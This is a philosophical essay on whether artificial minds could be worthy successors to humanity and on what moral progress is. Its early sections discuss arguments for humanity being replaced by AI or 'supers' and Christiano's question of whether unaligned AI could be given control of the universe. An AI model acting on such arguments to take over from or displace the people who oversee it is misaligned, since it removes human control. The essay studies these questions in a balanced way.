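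Danaher also considers the worry that artificial offspring might feel nothing. He replies that we can only infer other people's consciousness from their behaviour and by analogy with ourselves, so we should apply the same test to machines. But the analogy with other people is stronger, because they have brains like ours and nobody designed them to seem conscious. If the machines felt nothing, they might still preserve our libraries, but on a hedonist theory their lives would contain no good.

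The economist Robin Hanson goes further than Danaher, arguing in Quillette's *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (2023) that human-level AIs will literally be our descendants. He defines a person's "genes" as whatever parts of her encode her behaviour and that of her descendants. For at least the last ten thousand years, he says, most human genes in this sense have been in culture rather than DNA. He argues that we are now giving AIs our tendencies to express and value things like laughter, love, art, law and liberty, and that they will tend to pass these on to the AIs they help to build. Hanson compares fear of AIs to a proposal to keep everyone on Earth in case people in space, who would also be our descendants, one day outnumber those at home.

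This definition makes "descendant" a matter of degree, since an AI could inherit our jokes without our kindness. Hanson also argues that natural selection favours instincts to support one's descendants, however strange they are. But the spread of an instinct gives nobody a reason to hope that a particular lineage will prosper. In *A Successor Must be Adaptive*, an interview with Faggella, Hanson says that any successor must be adaptive. That makes sense if the successor is to last, but a well-adapted lineage can still be miserable.

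### The replacement argument

Many theories of value imply that mere succession is enough, though it may look too weak to satisfy anyone. FSH, a postdoctoral researcher at Hong Kong University, illustrates this in a draft paper about "supers", artificial minds that turn resources into well-being far more efficiently than humans do. Robert Nozick imagined such a creature, the "utility monster", in 1974 as an objection to utilitarianism. Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman argued in 2020 that digital minds might really be like this, partly because they could live through many subjective years in a short time.

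Suppose the resources for one happy human could support ten supers, each with 100 times as much well-being. Under the principle of Beneficent Replacement, a population improves if ten such supers replace one happy human and nothing else changes. A universe that can support exactly 100 humans, and starts with that many, contains 99 humans and 10 supers after one swap, and 1,000 supers and no humans after 100 swaps. If each swap is an improvement, and "better than" is transitive (if C is better than B and B is better than A, then C is better than A), the world without humans is the best in the series.

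On most of the usual views, every step is acceptable. The table shows the result of the first swap, assuming a well-being of 1 for each happy human and 100 for each super. Prioritarians give extra weight to the well-being of the worse off, here by adding the square roots of people's well-being levels. According to person-affecting views, it matters whether anyone in particular is better or worse off. In strong versions, one world can be better than another only if it is better for someone, while in weak versions this is one consideration among several.

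| View | Effect of the first swap | Is it an improvement? |
|---|---|---|
| Total | Total rises from 100 to 1,099 | Yes |
| Average | Average rises from 1 to about 10 | Yes |
| Critical level of 0.5 | Sum above the level rises from 50 to 1,044.5 | Yes |
| Prioritarian | Sum of square roots rises from 100 to 199 | Yes |
| Strong person-affecting | Nobody is better off than they would have been | No |
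| Weak person-affecting | No better in one respect, but possibly better in others | Possibly |

A critical-level view rejects the swap only if the level is above 111. But then even the supers' lives would make the world worse, and the best population would be empty. Ignoring well-being above the highest human level doesn't help either, since ten lives at that level still add more than one does.

Strong person-affecting views do block the argument, but they are very hard to accept. Suppose that we can use up the environment, raising our own well-being from 100 to 110, or conserve it. Different people will be born depending on our choice, and their well-being will be 50 if we use it up and 100 if we conserve it. If we used it up, nobody would be worse off than they would otherwise have been, so on a strong view that choice is not worse. FSH's draft rejects this as too implausible, and adds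 that such a view still wouldn't imply that a world without humans would be *worse*.

One could instead deny that supers are possible, that well-being is all that matters, or that we should always bring about the best outcome. FSH grants all three claims for the sake of argument, so that even people who accept them can use its defence of humanity.

That defence is a new theory, Group Prioritarianism, which gives extra weight to worse-off groups as well as, or instead of, worse-off individuals. One example in its favour is a choice between a reserve where 100 polar bears would each have 5 units of well-being a year, and a shopping mall that would give 1,000 people one extra unit each but wipe out the bears. The mall produces more well-being, 1,000 units against 500, but many people would think it the worse choice. FSH suggests that this is because the bears are a group with little well-being.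 Formally, if supers and humans have total well-being w_s and w_h, the value of the world is:

O = g(w_s) + g(w_h)

Here g is concave, meaning each extra unit of well-being adds less value the more a group already has. In this example, humans get x percent of all resources, supers get the other y percent, and supers get 1,000 times as much well-being from each unit. If g is the square root, the best division maximises √(1000y) + √x, which gives humans about 0.1 percent of resources. If g is the natural logarithm, the best division is half each, however efficiently supers turn resources into well-being.

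So replacement should stop at some point, but that point depends almost entirely on the choice of g. In the universe with room for 100 humans, 0.1 percent would support a tenth of a person, so if g were the square root, not even one human would be left. If there were room for 8 billion, about 8 million would be left.

The theory also depends on what counts as a group. If each individual is a separate group, the theory becomes ordinary prioritarianism, and if everyone belongs to one group, it becomes something like the total view. Both views favour replacement. FSH's rule of thumb is that a grouping matters if it helps to explain large differences in well-being, as dividing humans from supers would.

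Even with a sensible way of grouping people, the formula can count oppression as an improvement. If a society slightly oppressed bald people until they became a distinct group, the total score would rise, because two groups with about 500 units each score higher than one with 1,000. To avoid this, a defender could say that we can't compare populations that contain different groups. We would then have no reason to create supers, but we also couldn't say that creating the oppressed group made the world worse.

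The function g applies to a group's total well-being, and a handful of contented royals can have a smaller total than an enormous population whose lives are barely worth living. If g is concave enough, it could then be better to add one more royal with a mediocre life than to double the well-being of everyone in the large population. That is a bad result for a theory meant to help disadvantaged groups. The theory does show that someone who cares only about well-being can resist total replacement, but it doesn't express any special loyalty to humanity, since it would protect any group that was bad at turning resources into well-being.

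### Beneficence and attachment

The philosopher Derek Shiller argues in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* that once we can design artificial creatures with much better lives than ours, and support them more efficiently, we should let humanity die out and leave our resources to them. He assumes that such creatures could share every morally relevant feature of our minds, including consciousness, and that it would be fairly easy to leave out our cruelty, our unfulfillable desires and our ageing. Each generation of humans could be smaller than the last, and he doesn't propose to force anyone. The last humans would have their artificial progeny for company. Shiller claims that this would be "the good and decent thing", but he doesn't claim that we would be obliged to do it.

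Shiller's main premise is that we should greatly improve the well-being of future generations when this requires comparatively little sacrifice from us, even if it changes who will exist. He defends it by comparing it to a duty most people accept, not to do great damage to future generations for a small gain. Because our choices affect who is born, the damage may leave no particular person worse off than she would have been. It must then be wrong because we chose a future with less well-being over one with more. If so, we also have a reason to choose more well-being over less. This seems right, but Shiller leaves open how strong that reason is, and a reason to provide benefits could be much weaker than a reason not to do damage.

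He answers three objections:

- Imperfection makes life deeper. Shiller replies that designers could include whatever imperfections are valuable, and that we are unlikely to have exactly the right ones by luck.
- We could improve humans instead. He expects this to be harder than starting afresh, and human bodies would still need a lot of food and space.
- Humanity adds to the world's diversity. Artificial creatures could be far more varied than humans, he thinks, and a token human population would preserve whatever value there is in having the species around.

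What remains is attachment to our own kind, which Shiller compares to bias in favour of one's own sex or race. Scheffler rejects this view of attachment. In lectures on future generations, he argues that we care about them for reasons of love, interest, value and reciprocity, all of which depend on things we already value. He draws on G. A. Cohen, who pointed out that a utilitarian is indifferent between adding something worth 5 without destroying anything and destroying something worth 5 to add something worth 10. A person who values a friend or an old family rug is not indifferent, and Scheffler thinks she is right. In his view, to value something is to be attached to it, and nobody can be attached in this way to something that has never existed. So we have reasons to preserve human life and culture that don't apply to creating supers, even if supers would be better off. Scheffler allows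 that other reasons can sometimes be stronger.

The philosopher Hilary Greaves objects that Scheffler describes what we care about, when the question is what we have reason to care about. She adds that if our reasons are that future generations make our own lives more meaningful, there is something grotesque about dwelling on those reasons when the happiness of quadrillions is at stake. Scheffler does mean to give reasons and not only descriptions, and it is hard to see what could justify love for a particular person except facts about her and one's history with her. But the objection does show that such reasons are limited, because humanity's attachment to itself gives an impartial judge no reason to prefer humanity, just as my attachment to my friends gives a stranger no reason to prefer them.

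Scheffler's view raises another problem for Shiller's argument, which depends on human extinction doing us little harm. If Scheffler is right about the infertility case, extinction would take much of the meaning out of the last generations' lives. The harm would be small only if the artificial creatures carried on enough of what we value, as Danaher thinks they could. Shiller's argument therefore requires the creatures to inherit something from us, even though his stated reason for making them concerns only how well they would live.

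People's attachments don't always give them a reason to favour the human species. Someone might be loyal to everyone now alive, and to their languages and institutions, without being loyal to whoever shares their DNA in fifty thousand years. Someone attached to science and music could accept artificial heirs, but someone attached to people with human bodies, childhoods and faces will think that something has been lost, even if the heirs are excellent musicians.

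### Strangers worth handing the future to

The AI researcher Paul Christiano asks what would make an "unaligned" AI, one that is not trying to do what humans want, a good successor. He counts it as one if he would rather give it control of the universe than take a gamble with a 10 percent chance of extinction and a 90 percent chance of an aligned AI. *Thinking about morally valuable unaligned AI*, a response to Christiano's 2018 post, considers whether such an AI could be valuable by our standards as well as its own.

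Christiano argues that an AI might be conscious, so that we ought not to mistreat it, and still want to do worthless things with the stars. People who feel compassion for AIs may confuse caring about their welfare with approving of whatever the AIs choose. He adds that it will be possible to build AIs that are very good at seeming sympathetic. He thinks comparing AIs to our corporations is just as accurate as the optimists' comparison to our children. If AIs are like corporations, the future might belong to an automated PepsiCo pursuing some equivalent of profit.

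He thinks that some unaligned AIs would be good successors, and his reason also applies to the aliens. If a civilisation arose in much the same way as ours, the golden rule suggests treating it as we would want it to treat us. He imagines simulating a world in which intelligent life evolves, and eventually giving its inhabitants control of ours. If every civilisation did this, each would in effect move to another world, which seems better than each running a 10 percent risk of extinction. Because selfish civilisations could exploit generous ones, he would hand over control only to simulated people who had shown that they would do the same for others.

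Aliens who cared about friendship and truth would inherit nothing from us, but they would resemble us in the ways that matter. Resemblance may therefore explain much of the value that inheritance seemed to have. On this view, raising artificial minds in human culture is a good way to make them care about friendship and truth, but the aliens would be nearly as good. This view fits a hope for the world better than a hope for our own projects, since the aliens would never finish anything we started.

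Christiano guesses that unaligned AIs would recover about 25 percent of the value lost by not building aligned ones, but he says that further thought could move this to zero or above 90 percent. *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* argues that many low estimates rest on the stereotype of a "paperclip maximizer", an AI whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It supports this with a Twitter poll, which is weak evidence, but it is fair to ask critics why an AI's aims would have so little value. Christiano would still strongly prefer an aligned AI because it would leave people time to think before doing anything irreversible.

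### How different our own descendants may be

In *Does AI risk “other” the AIs?*, Carlsmith reconstructs another of Hanson's arguments against treating artificial successors as outsiders. People fear AIs more than future humans because they expect AIs to be more violent and to have values that would make the future worthless. Hanson thinks AIs will be more like us than people expect, since they will have to fit into human roles and obey human laws. He also thinks future humans will be less like us. Human values have changed enormously, mostly through competition and economic and technological change rather than reflection, and he expects these pressures to continue. If our distant biological descendants will be as strange to us as AIs would be, he concludes, it is arbitrary to embrace one and fear the other.

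Carlsmith finds the part about AIs under-argued. An AI that does a job well may not share the values of the person who used to do it, and laws may not restrain AIs that hold most of the power. Heirs also differ in what they do to their predecessors, and *2012 Robin Hanson comment on intelligence explosion evidence* includes the reply that later generations have seldom had both the ability and the desire to exterminate their ancestors. Biological descendants also share a genetic inheritance that probably limits how far their values can drift over a few thousand years, though the limit would be much weaker once they could edit their genes.

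Carlsmith takes the point about future humans more seriously but draws the opposite conclusion. If our descendants' values would make the future worthless by our standards, even after we had fully understood and reflected on them, he thinks we have a reason to worry about those descendants too, not a reason to stop worrying about AIs. Hanson objects to controlling what future minds will value, which he compares to brainwashing. In response, Carlsmith imagines a boulder rolling towards a button that will create Sally, who cares only about paperclips. Someone who diverts the boulder to a button that creates Bill, who cares about moral duties, has not brainwashed Sally, because she never exists.

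He still feels uneasy about such control, and so do many people who are glad that the ancient Greeks didn't fix our values for us. But almost everyone is glad to have their own values, and beings who loved suffering would be equally glad that we hadn't interfered with theirs. Carlsmith suggests asking instead whether the Greeks themselves would be glad, if they could reflect on what we have become. Perhaps Aristotle would have given up his defence of slavery if someone had explained what was wrong with it. If so, binding later generations to it would have been a mistake by his own standards. If Hanson is right that reasons had little to do with the change, Aristotle might have understood us perfectly and still been appalled, and our descent from his world would have given him little reason to welcome us.

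## What moral progress is

Philosophers who write about moral progress almost all give the abolition of slavery as an example, but they agree much less about why it counts as progress. In *Is There Progress in Morality?* (2002), Dale Jamieson gave a minimal definition, that moral progress occurs when a later state of affairs is better than an earlier one or when right acts become more common. The philosopher Federico Bina finds this too vague because it doesn't specify how the later state must be better or which acts are right.

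A change can also meet one half of the definition without the other. If a famine struck a village and its people began to share their food, right acts would become more common while the state of affairs got worse. Musschenga and Meynen (2017), in *Moral Progress*, keep only the first half as a definition and treat the second as one possible sign of progress. They also require a causal link between the earlier state and the later one. An architect who changes a design at random and happens to improve it hasn't made progress in designing the house. Lumer (2025), in *Moral progress*, adds that the improvement must have some permanence, so a single gift to a beggar doesn't count. Even with these additions, it's unclear what sort of cause an improvement must have and whether anyone has to intend it.

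### Broad and narrow conceptions

On a broad conception, any morally desirable change is moral progress. On a narrow conception, only some such changes are. Sauer, Blunden and colleagues (2021), in *Moral progress*, a survey of the field, find defenders of both. Three cases show the difference:

- A terrible tyrant dies of cancer, and his subjects' lives improve.
- A king suppresses private violence in order to strengthen his own power, and homicide falls.
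- Campaigners argue for decades that slavery is wrong, and eventually persuade a country to abolish it.

All three changes are desirable. The best-known narrow conception comes from Buchanan and Powell's *The Evolution of Moral Progress*, which distinguishes three senses of the term.

| Sense of "moral progress" | Tyrant's death | Fall in homicide | Abolition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any morally desirable change | Yes | Yes | Yes |
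| A desirable change that people bring about, from whatever motive | No | Yes | Yes |
| A desirable change that involves the use or improvement of moral capacities | No | No | Yes |

They use "moral capacities" to mean such things as having moral concepts, following moral arguments, caring about consistency and acting from moral motives. They reject the weakest sense of moral progress and call the most demanding one progress "in the robust sense". But they also accept the middle sense, and think the choice between the two makes little difference to most of their book.

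Historical changes are harder to classify than these cases. The sociologist Norbert Elias and the psychologist Steven Pinker attribute the long fall in European homicide mainly to stronger states and to markets that rewarded peaceful dealings with strangers. If they are right, the early part of the fall was not moral progress in the robust sense. But Buchanan and Powell think many people have since internalised a norm against killing that covers strangers as well as members of their own group, so the later part may qualify. Some scholars also argue that economic interests helped the campaign against slavery. Buchanan and Powell therefore require only that moral capacities play a significant part in a change for it to count as moral progress in that sense.

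Their requirement can also be met by either using or improving these capacities. Suppose a company sold a drug that made people more sympathetic. If the results were good, this would be moral progress in the robust sense even if the company cared only about profit, because its customers' moral capacities would have improved.

Lumer rejects any requirement about motives for moral progress. If a parliament has to decide whether to keep a police force founded by a selfish king, the king's selfishness is irrelevant to whether the force is worth keeping. Laws with penalties are also meant to influence people who lack moral motives, so it would be odd to deny that such a law has succeeded just because the people who obey it lack them. The argument is persuasive about which institutions to keep, but Lumer's broader conclusion rests on his premise that only well-being has moral value in itself, which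 makes good intentions valuable only as means. Many followers of Kant would reject that premise, since they think a happier world is morally better only if people act better.

Hanno Sauer, the lead author of the survey, also prefers a wide conception in his book *Moral Teleology*. According to Bina, he complains that Buchanan and Powell give no reason for their distinction except that they find it important. Sauer also argues that nearly all large gains in health, wealth and safety came from people cooperating to improve human life, so few real improvements would fail the test. Even deaths from lightning have fallen because of better forecasting, medicine and electrical systems. Bina replies with the example of the Black Death, which killed so many workers that the survivors could demand higher wages. This weakened the feudal system and helped bring about more inclusive institutions. Nobody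 planned this, so the distinction separates some important cases.

The best reason to distinguish improvements by their motives may be practical. Bina argues that people who improve things for reasons they understand can explain the change to others, defend it and repeat it elsewhere. If people refrain from murder only because they fear the police, murder may return when the state weakens. Lumer points out that later generations can learn to value an institution whatever its founder wanted, so one with a selfish origin can still last. Still, even if motives have no value in themselves, knowing what brought about an improvement can help predict whether it will last.

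### Types of moral progress

Buchanan and Powell don't derive their account from a general theory of ethics. They begin with changes that most people would call progress and sort them into ten types, which Sauer and colleagues condense and supplement. The main ones are:

- A wider moral circle: people recognise the moral standing of beings they used to disregard. During the campaign against slavery, for example, more people came to accept that Africans had the same basic moral status as everyone else.
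- Proper moralization: people come to see that something they had thought acceptable is wrong. In sixteenth-century Paris, people burned cats as public entertainment.
- Proper demoralization: people stop condemning something that was never wrong, such as marriage between people of different races.
- Better moral concepts: the concept of sexual harassment helped victims to explain what was wrong with the way others treated them, and to organise against it.
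- Better moral motivation: people feel sympathy for anyone who suffers, where they once felt it only for their family or group, and they act on it more often.
- Gains in welfare: people live longer, largely because of markets and medical knowledge.

Gains in welfare are moral progress on the broad conception, but on the narrow one they count only when moral capacities play a part, as when a new respect for human rights ends cruel punishments.

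Another type of progress on Buchanan and Powell's list is a change in how people understand morality itself. Some philosophers have thought of morality as a bargain among people who can help or harm one another. Buchanan and Powell consider it progress that many people have abandoned this view and now think a being can have moral standing regardless of what it can do for us or to us. The change matters a great deal for future generations, because people living ten thousand years from now can neither reward nor punish us, and we would owe them nothing if morality were a bargain. Buchanan and Powell also count it as progress that more people now recognise obligations of justice to those who come later.

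The list relies heavily on words like "proper" and "better". Bina objects that we learn little from being told that moral progress includes developing better moral norms, when we want to know which norms are better. Greater obedience to a bad norm is a step backwards. The list is more useful as a test of theories, which is how Buchanan and Powell mainly use it. If a theory of moral progress can't accommodate the end of bans on interracial marriage, for instance, the theory is flawed.

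### Theory, conduct and the state of the world

Moral progress can also occur in any of three areas that Lumer distinguishes. Moral theory improves when people learn more about ethics. Moral practice improves when a society's norms, motives and conduct improve. The world improves when people's lives go better by moral standards, whatever the cause. Parfit's hope for non-religious ethics was for progress in moral theory, and his hope that our successors would prevent most suffering was for progress in the world.

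One of these can rise while another falls. In the famine-stricken village, conduct improves as the world gets worse. The reverse would happen if a generation became more selfish but a new vaccine more than made up for the harm. For animals, theory and the world have arguably moved in opposite directions. Philosophers have argued since the 1970s that animals' interests deserve much more weight, and the idea has gained many supporters. But Bina notes that the number of animals suffering at human hands has been rising, and that several writers consider this one of the clearest examples of moral regress.

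Musschenga and Meynen assume that the parts of morality depend on one another, so genuine progress will show up in beliefs, motives, behaviour and institutions alike. Lumer similarly expects better ethics to improve behaviour in the long run, though he thinks the spread of ethical improvements has so far had only a very moderate influence on practice. The example of animals suggests that better ethics can take a very long time to change behaviour.

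Albersmeier (2022), in *The Concept of Moral Progress*, therefore distinguishes moral progress from merely ethical progress and from improvements in the world that have nothing to do with moral agents. According to the publisher's summary, moral progress can't happen merely in theory or by a fluke. On this view, if philosophers found the theory of population that eluded Parfit but nobody acted on it, they would have made ethical progress without making any moral progress.

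### Five criteria

None of these distinctions determines which changes are for the better. Philosophers have proposed several criteria, but a change that is an improvement by one criterion is sometimes a decline by another.

Peter Singer revived the topic in 1981 with his expanding circle of moral concern, which grows from the family and tribe to the nation, all of humanity and other animals. Sauer and colleagues interpret him as using this expansion to decide what counts as progress. Buchanan and Powell mention a more charitable interpretation, in which he leaves open whether there are other kinds of progress. If expansion is the criterion, some doubtful changes count as progress. For example, if people came to care so much about strangers that their ties with neighbours and relatives withered, the circle would have grown, but this could be a loss by a criterion that values close relationships,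 such as Nussbaum's below.

A smaller circle can also be an improvement. If a society protects sacred objects as though they had interests, and people suffer for it, the society makes progress when it stops. Sauer lists contraction of the circle as a separate type of moral progress. Singer could answer that only beings with interests belong in the circle, but then he needs to say which beings those are before he can use its size to measure progress. Some improvements don't change the circle's size, as when people stopped fighting duels or condemning sex before marriage.

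A classical utilitarian measures progress by total happiness. Musschenga and Meynen describe a Latin American government that moves a group of people out of the Amazon rainforest so that it can mine for gold. If the rest of the country gains more happiness than the group loses, the utilitarian counts this as progress. A Kantian would call it a loss, because the government treats the group merely as a means to other people's wealth.

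A Kantian criterion might instead measure progress by the share of a society's actions that people perform out of respect for others as ends in themselves. Buchanan and Powell consider it progress that doctors have become less paternalistic and more respectful of patients' autonomy. Suppose doctors used to conceal fatal diagnoses and now reveal them out of respect, but many patients spend their last months in fear as a result. This change is progress by the Kantian criterion but a loss by the utilitarian one.

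The Kantian criterion is very hard to apply because people often don't know their own motives. It also measures progress by the share of respectful actions, which creates a problem like the one Parfit found in the average view of population. An epidemic that killed the least respectful people would raise that share without making anyone more respectful.

Martha Nussbaum measures progress by ten central capabilities, which she thinks governments should secure for everyone, at least up to a minimum level. Each is a freedom to do or be something in an important area of life, such as bodily health, practical reason, affiliation with others, play or control over one's environment. Suppose a government cuts popular services to help a few severely disabled citizens reach the minimum. This is progress by Nussbaum's criterion if everyone else stays above the minimum, but a loss by the utilitarian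 one if the others lose more happiness than the disabled citizens gain.

Sauer and colleagues favour a criterion with many dimensions because people who focus on one value tend to overlook others. This is a good reason to consult a list of capabilities like Nussbaum's, but we still face Sidgwick's problem of weighing separate ends whenever one capability improves and another declines.

Bina hopes to unify the other criteria through agency. He takes agency to be the ability to imagine different goals and ways of living, to revise one's values in light of new information, and to act on them without being ruled by habit, bias or social pressure. He thinks equality and well-being are valuable only when they increase agency. A change can be progress because it increases agency or because people used their agency to bring it about.

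He tests this on several imaginary societies. He does not count it as moral progress when everyone becomes happier by luck, with no increase in agency, but he does when people deliberately improve the well-being of the worst off. If the better off sink to the level of the worst off, there is no progress, even if somebody intended it. He could therefore judge a public health campaign differently from a disease dying out naturally, although the patients gain the same relief.

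Many people believe that modern life has given individuals more freedom but weakened community and solidarity. If they are right, and people have more agency but are lonelier and less happy, the change is progress by Bina's criterion but a loss by the utilitarian one. Bina considers an extreme version in which people in one world become highly autonomous but use their freedom so badly that they are miserable until the sun burns out, while another world contains blissful creatures with hardly any autonomy. A utilitarian would much prefer the second.

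Bina first replies that neither world is realistic. Misery and poverty limit what people can do, and studies of actual societies find that well-being and autonomy usually rise together. He adds that the two worlds are impossible on objective-list theories that treat autonomy as necessary for well-being. He also asks whether we would accept a kindly form of slavery that left both slaves and owners content. Most people wouldn't, which is good evidence that freedom matters apart from happiness, but not that happiness matters only because of freedom.

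His view of animals makes that second claim harder to accept. He says that a natural catastrophe that made huge numbers of animals suffer and die before humans existed, like the one that killed the dinosaurs, would not be regress of any kind. One can agree that it was nobody's *moral* failure and still think that the world got worse.

### Local and global claims

Many philosophers make only local claims about moral progress, because the criteria conflict and a single change often has both good and bad effects. Buchanan and Powell say that the decline of slavery was progress, other things being equal. They don't infer that the world as a whole became morally better, since things may have got worse elsewhere. Michele Moody-Adams holds that moral progress is always local.

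Nobody knows enough about two whole societies to compare everything that matters in them. Gains also tend to bring losses. Bina gives the example of antibiotics, which cure infections but breed resistant bacteria when doctors and patients overuse them. Some gains and losses may be impossible to weigh against each other, even with all the evidence.

Musschenga and Meynen distinguish three versions of this last problem, which philosophers call incommensurability. Sometimes neither of two societies is better in some respect, such as freedom, but they aren't equal in it either. Sometimes a gain in one value can't make up for a loss in another. For example, many people think that no amount of money could make up for the loss of a human life. And sometimes two values, such as pleasure and fairness, have no common unit of measurement. The philosopher Philip Kitcher thinks that we can sometimes add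 up the gains and losses and sometimes can't. His account doesn't determine whether the shift from "primitive" to "civilized" life was progress, but he thinks we can still know how to improve things from where we are now.

This matters because the claim that the future will be better is usually a global one. If only local claims make sense, we can hope that our descendants will abolish poverty or treat animals well, but not that their world will be morally better than ours.

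But the case against global claims isn't that strong. A lack of evidence limits what we can know about the world as a whole, but doesn't show that there is nothing to know. Incommensurability is a problem only for people who recognise more than one basic value, or who doubt that we can measure the one they recognise. Even they can make a global claim when one state of the world is better in some respects and worse in none. If our descendants were happier, freer, kinder and more just than we are, and this harmed no animals or other beings, nobody would need to weigh these goods against each other. Sauer, who is more ambitious than most, argues that social change in general is biased towards moral improvement. For that to be true overall, and not only of particular practices, either the improvements must come without serious losses or there must be some way of weighing the losses.

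### Happier or kinder posthumans

Posthumans could make the conflict between the criteria much worse. Among humans, happiness and freedom usually go together, so it may not matter much which one we measure. The philosopher Jeremy Evans suggests using population welfare as a proxy for moral progress because it tracks progress reliably, even if the two aren't the same. But people who could redesign their descendants' minds might make them content with very few choices. Bina's evidence about actual societies would then no longer apply.

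We can imagine two posthuman worlds, each with as many inhabitants as ours. In the first, they are happier than we are but less free, perhaps because a benevolent authority makes their decisions and they never want to disobey it. In the second, they are kinder than we are but less happy, perhaps because they feel every stranger's pain as keenly as their own.

| Criterion | Happier but less free | Kinder but less happy |
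|---|---|---|
| Expanding circle | No change, if the same beings count | Progress, if their kindness extends to beings we neglect |
| Total happiness | Progress | Loss |
| Respect for persons as ends | Loss, if the authority disregards their capacity to choose | Progress, if they respect others as well as pitying them |
| Nussbaum's capabilities | Loss, if they fall below the minimum in practical reason or control over their environment | Progress, if their relationships improve and no capability suffers |
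| Agency | Not progress, unless greater agency is likely to follow | Progress, if they also gain agency; no loss if they freely accept less happiness for that purpose |

The first world resembles the kindly slavery in Bina's example, except that the posthumans might be incapable of wanting anything else. This makes their contentment more secure, so a utilitarian has even less reason to object. For Bina, it makes things worse because it removes the chance that they will question how they live.

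The second world could come about through biomedical moral enhancement, the use of drugs or other technology to improve people's moral motives or reasoning. Sauer and colleagues mention the hormone oxytocin, which some evidence suggests makes people more trusting and helpful. But trusting people is good only when they deserve it, and kind people can be easy to exploit. Such a change would improve the posthumans' moral capacities only if they could also judge when kindness was called for.

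The choice between a broad and a narrow conception of moral progress also affects the verdicts. Suppose a utilitarian accepts Buchanan and Powell's most demanding sense of the term, and a company created the happier posthumans in the first world for profit, without improving their moral capacities. She would think that world better than ours but would not call the change moral progress. In the second world, the posthumans have kinder motives, but she would not call that change moral progress either, because the world has less happiness in it and she would therefore think it worse than ours.

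## How moral progress can be judged from inside a morality

Most people take the values by which they judge the future, such as happiness, respect for persons or agency, from the society that brought them up, which makes it hard for them to tell whether that society has improved. G. W. F. Hegel, for example, divided world history into four stages of growing freedom. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Progress*, his account begins with the despotisms of China, India and Persia, passes through Greece and Rome, and ends in his own time and place, the constitutional monarchy of Prussia. Evan Williams (2015), in *The Possibility of an Ongoing Moral Catastrophe*, notes that the Romans also considered themselves civilised, because they had abolished human sacrifice, although they still owned slaves and crucified people.

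The philosopher Charles Larmore concludes that stories of progress are merely instruments of "self-congratulation". One way to spell out the charge is as follows:

1. We judge other ages by the values we have now.
2. We have these values because of the history that led up to us.
3. In that history, recent values mostly resemble ours more than ancient ones do.
4. So the history of our values will look like an ascent to us, whatever direction it took.
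5. So the fact that it looks like an ascent is no evidence that it was one.

A simple model shows how strong the illusion could be. Suppose a society's values are a point on a line and move one unit left or right at random each century. After t centuries, they will typically be about √t units from where they started. People who look back will find that the values of a hundred centuries ago were about ten units from their own, those of twenty-five centuries ago about five, and those of the last century one. This will look to them like a long approach to the right values, although the changes were random. Such change is an example of value drift, which is change in values that need not be improvement.

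The model also applies to the future. In a hundred centuries, our descendants' values will typically be about ten units from ours, which will be a decline by our standards but an improvement by theirs.

The argument, however, applies only to changes in values, and people often fail to live up to the values they have. Someone who thinks animals matter can see that more of them now suffer at human hands, so by her own values the present is worse in this respect. Some philosophers even think that their society's values have got worse. Sauer and colleagues mention Alasdair MacIntyre, who argued that the Enlightenment left Western morality incoherent by abandoning Aristotle's idea that human life has a natural purpose. The last step of the argument is also open to question. Astronomers judge old theories by current ones and find later theories better than earlier ones, but nobody infers from this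 that astronomy hasn't progressed. We have independent reasons to trust the methods that produced the current theories. The last step therefore depends on whether we have similar reasons to trust whatever produced our values.

### Contented descendants and appalled ancestors

In *Redesigning Humans*, Gregory Stock predicts that people a thousand years from now will see our era as strange and primitive, a time when people died of awful diseases after only seventy or eighty years. In *We Can Flourish as More than Human*, Blackford (2004) finds this plausible but asks whether they would be *right* to prefer their way of life to ours.

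He answers with Aldous Huxley's novel *Brave New World*. Most of its characters consider themselves happy, get nearly everything they want, and would be repelled by the frustration and instability of our society. But their rulers have brought this about by removing love, friendship, genuine art, most science and all but the most trivial achievements. Most readers find that world repugnant and would do a great deal to prevent it.

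Even a hedonist who thinks the readers are mistaken shouldn't rely on the inhabitants' approval, because the rulers have shaped their desires to fit the society and might have got them to approve of a much less pleasant one. Desires also adapt in real life, though less deliberately. Blackford cites Martha Nussbaum's observation that people who live in severe deprivation often get used to what they have and stop wanting more. Because their contentment results from the deprivation, it isn't evidence that they live well.

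Disapproval by ancestors is no more reliable. A Mississippi planter of 1850 who was shown an accurate picture of the state today, with black judges and racially mixed marriages, would probably have seen a moral collapse. He could have thought so even if he understood the consequences of abolition. Williams points out that Southerners were right to say abolition would damage their economy and disrupt their way of life. Their mistake was to think that these harms could outweigh the importance of ending slavery.

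If we could see our distant descendants and were appalled, we might be in the position of Huxley's readers or of the planter. We would feel much the same in either case, so we need some other way to tell the two cases apart.

### Moral truth and convergence

Realists think the truth distinguishes the two cases. They hold that moral progress consists in discovering moral facts and living by them. Peter Singer thinks people do this by reasoning, which lets them set aside their selfish desires and tribal loyalties. Thomas Nagel thinks this is true of only some moral progress. He says there were always reasons against slavery that people could have recognised. But he thinks nobody under feudalism could have grasped the reasons for freedom of religion, however well they reasoned, because those reasons depend on a modern understanding of the state and the individual. If Nagel is right, our descendants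 might hold values for good reasons that we couldn't understand even if they explained them to us.

Realism explains what moral progress would be, but not how to recognise it. Huemer (2016), in *A Liberal Realist Answer to Debunking Skepticism*, looks for evidence that doesn't assume our values are right. He points out that societies all over the world have been moving towards liberalism, by which he means treating people as moral equals, respecting individual dignity and opposing gratuitous violence and coercion. The European murder rate fell from about 35 per 100,000 people a year in 1300 to about 3 today. No country was a democracy by modern standards in 1800, but about half were when he was writing. Every country has outlawed slavery.

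Huemer doesn't think these changes look like a random walk, because they form a coherent outlook, have gone in the same direction for centuries and have affected nearly every society. He also doubts that biological evolution can explain them. If liberal values helped people to reproduce, they should have appeared long before recorded history. If they didn't help, evolution explains the illiberal past but not the present. And if they have only recently begun to help, the genes for them would have had to spread impossibly fast. For example, Americans turned against segregation in the 1960s too quickly for the cause to be racists having fewer children.

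Huemer's own explanation is that liberalism is correct and people are slowly finding this out. In each generation, a few people are slightly less biased than their contemporaries. They tend to be writers, professors or leaders, so they can influence others, and the next reformers start from where they left off. John Locke argued for tolerating people of other religions, but not atheists. Once people had accepted his argument, it was easier for them to see that they should tolerate atheists too.

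This would answer the self-congratulation problem for morality as it does for astronomy. Most of us have never checked the evidence that the Earth is 4.5 billion years old. We believe it because our culture does, and in most earlier cultures we would have believed something false. Huemer thinks we still know the Earth's age, because our culture's belief came from a reliable process. He says the same of our belief that slavery is wrong.

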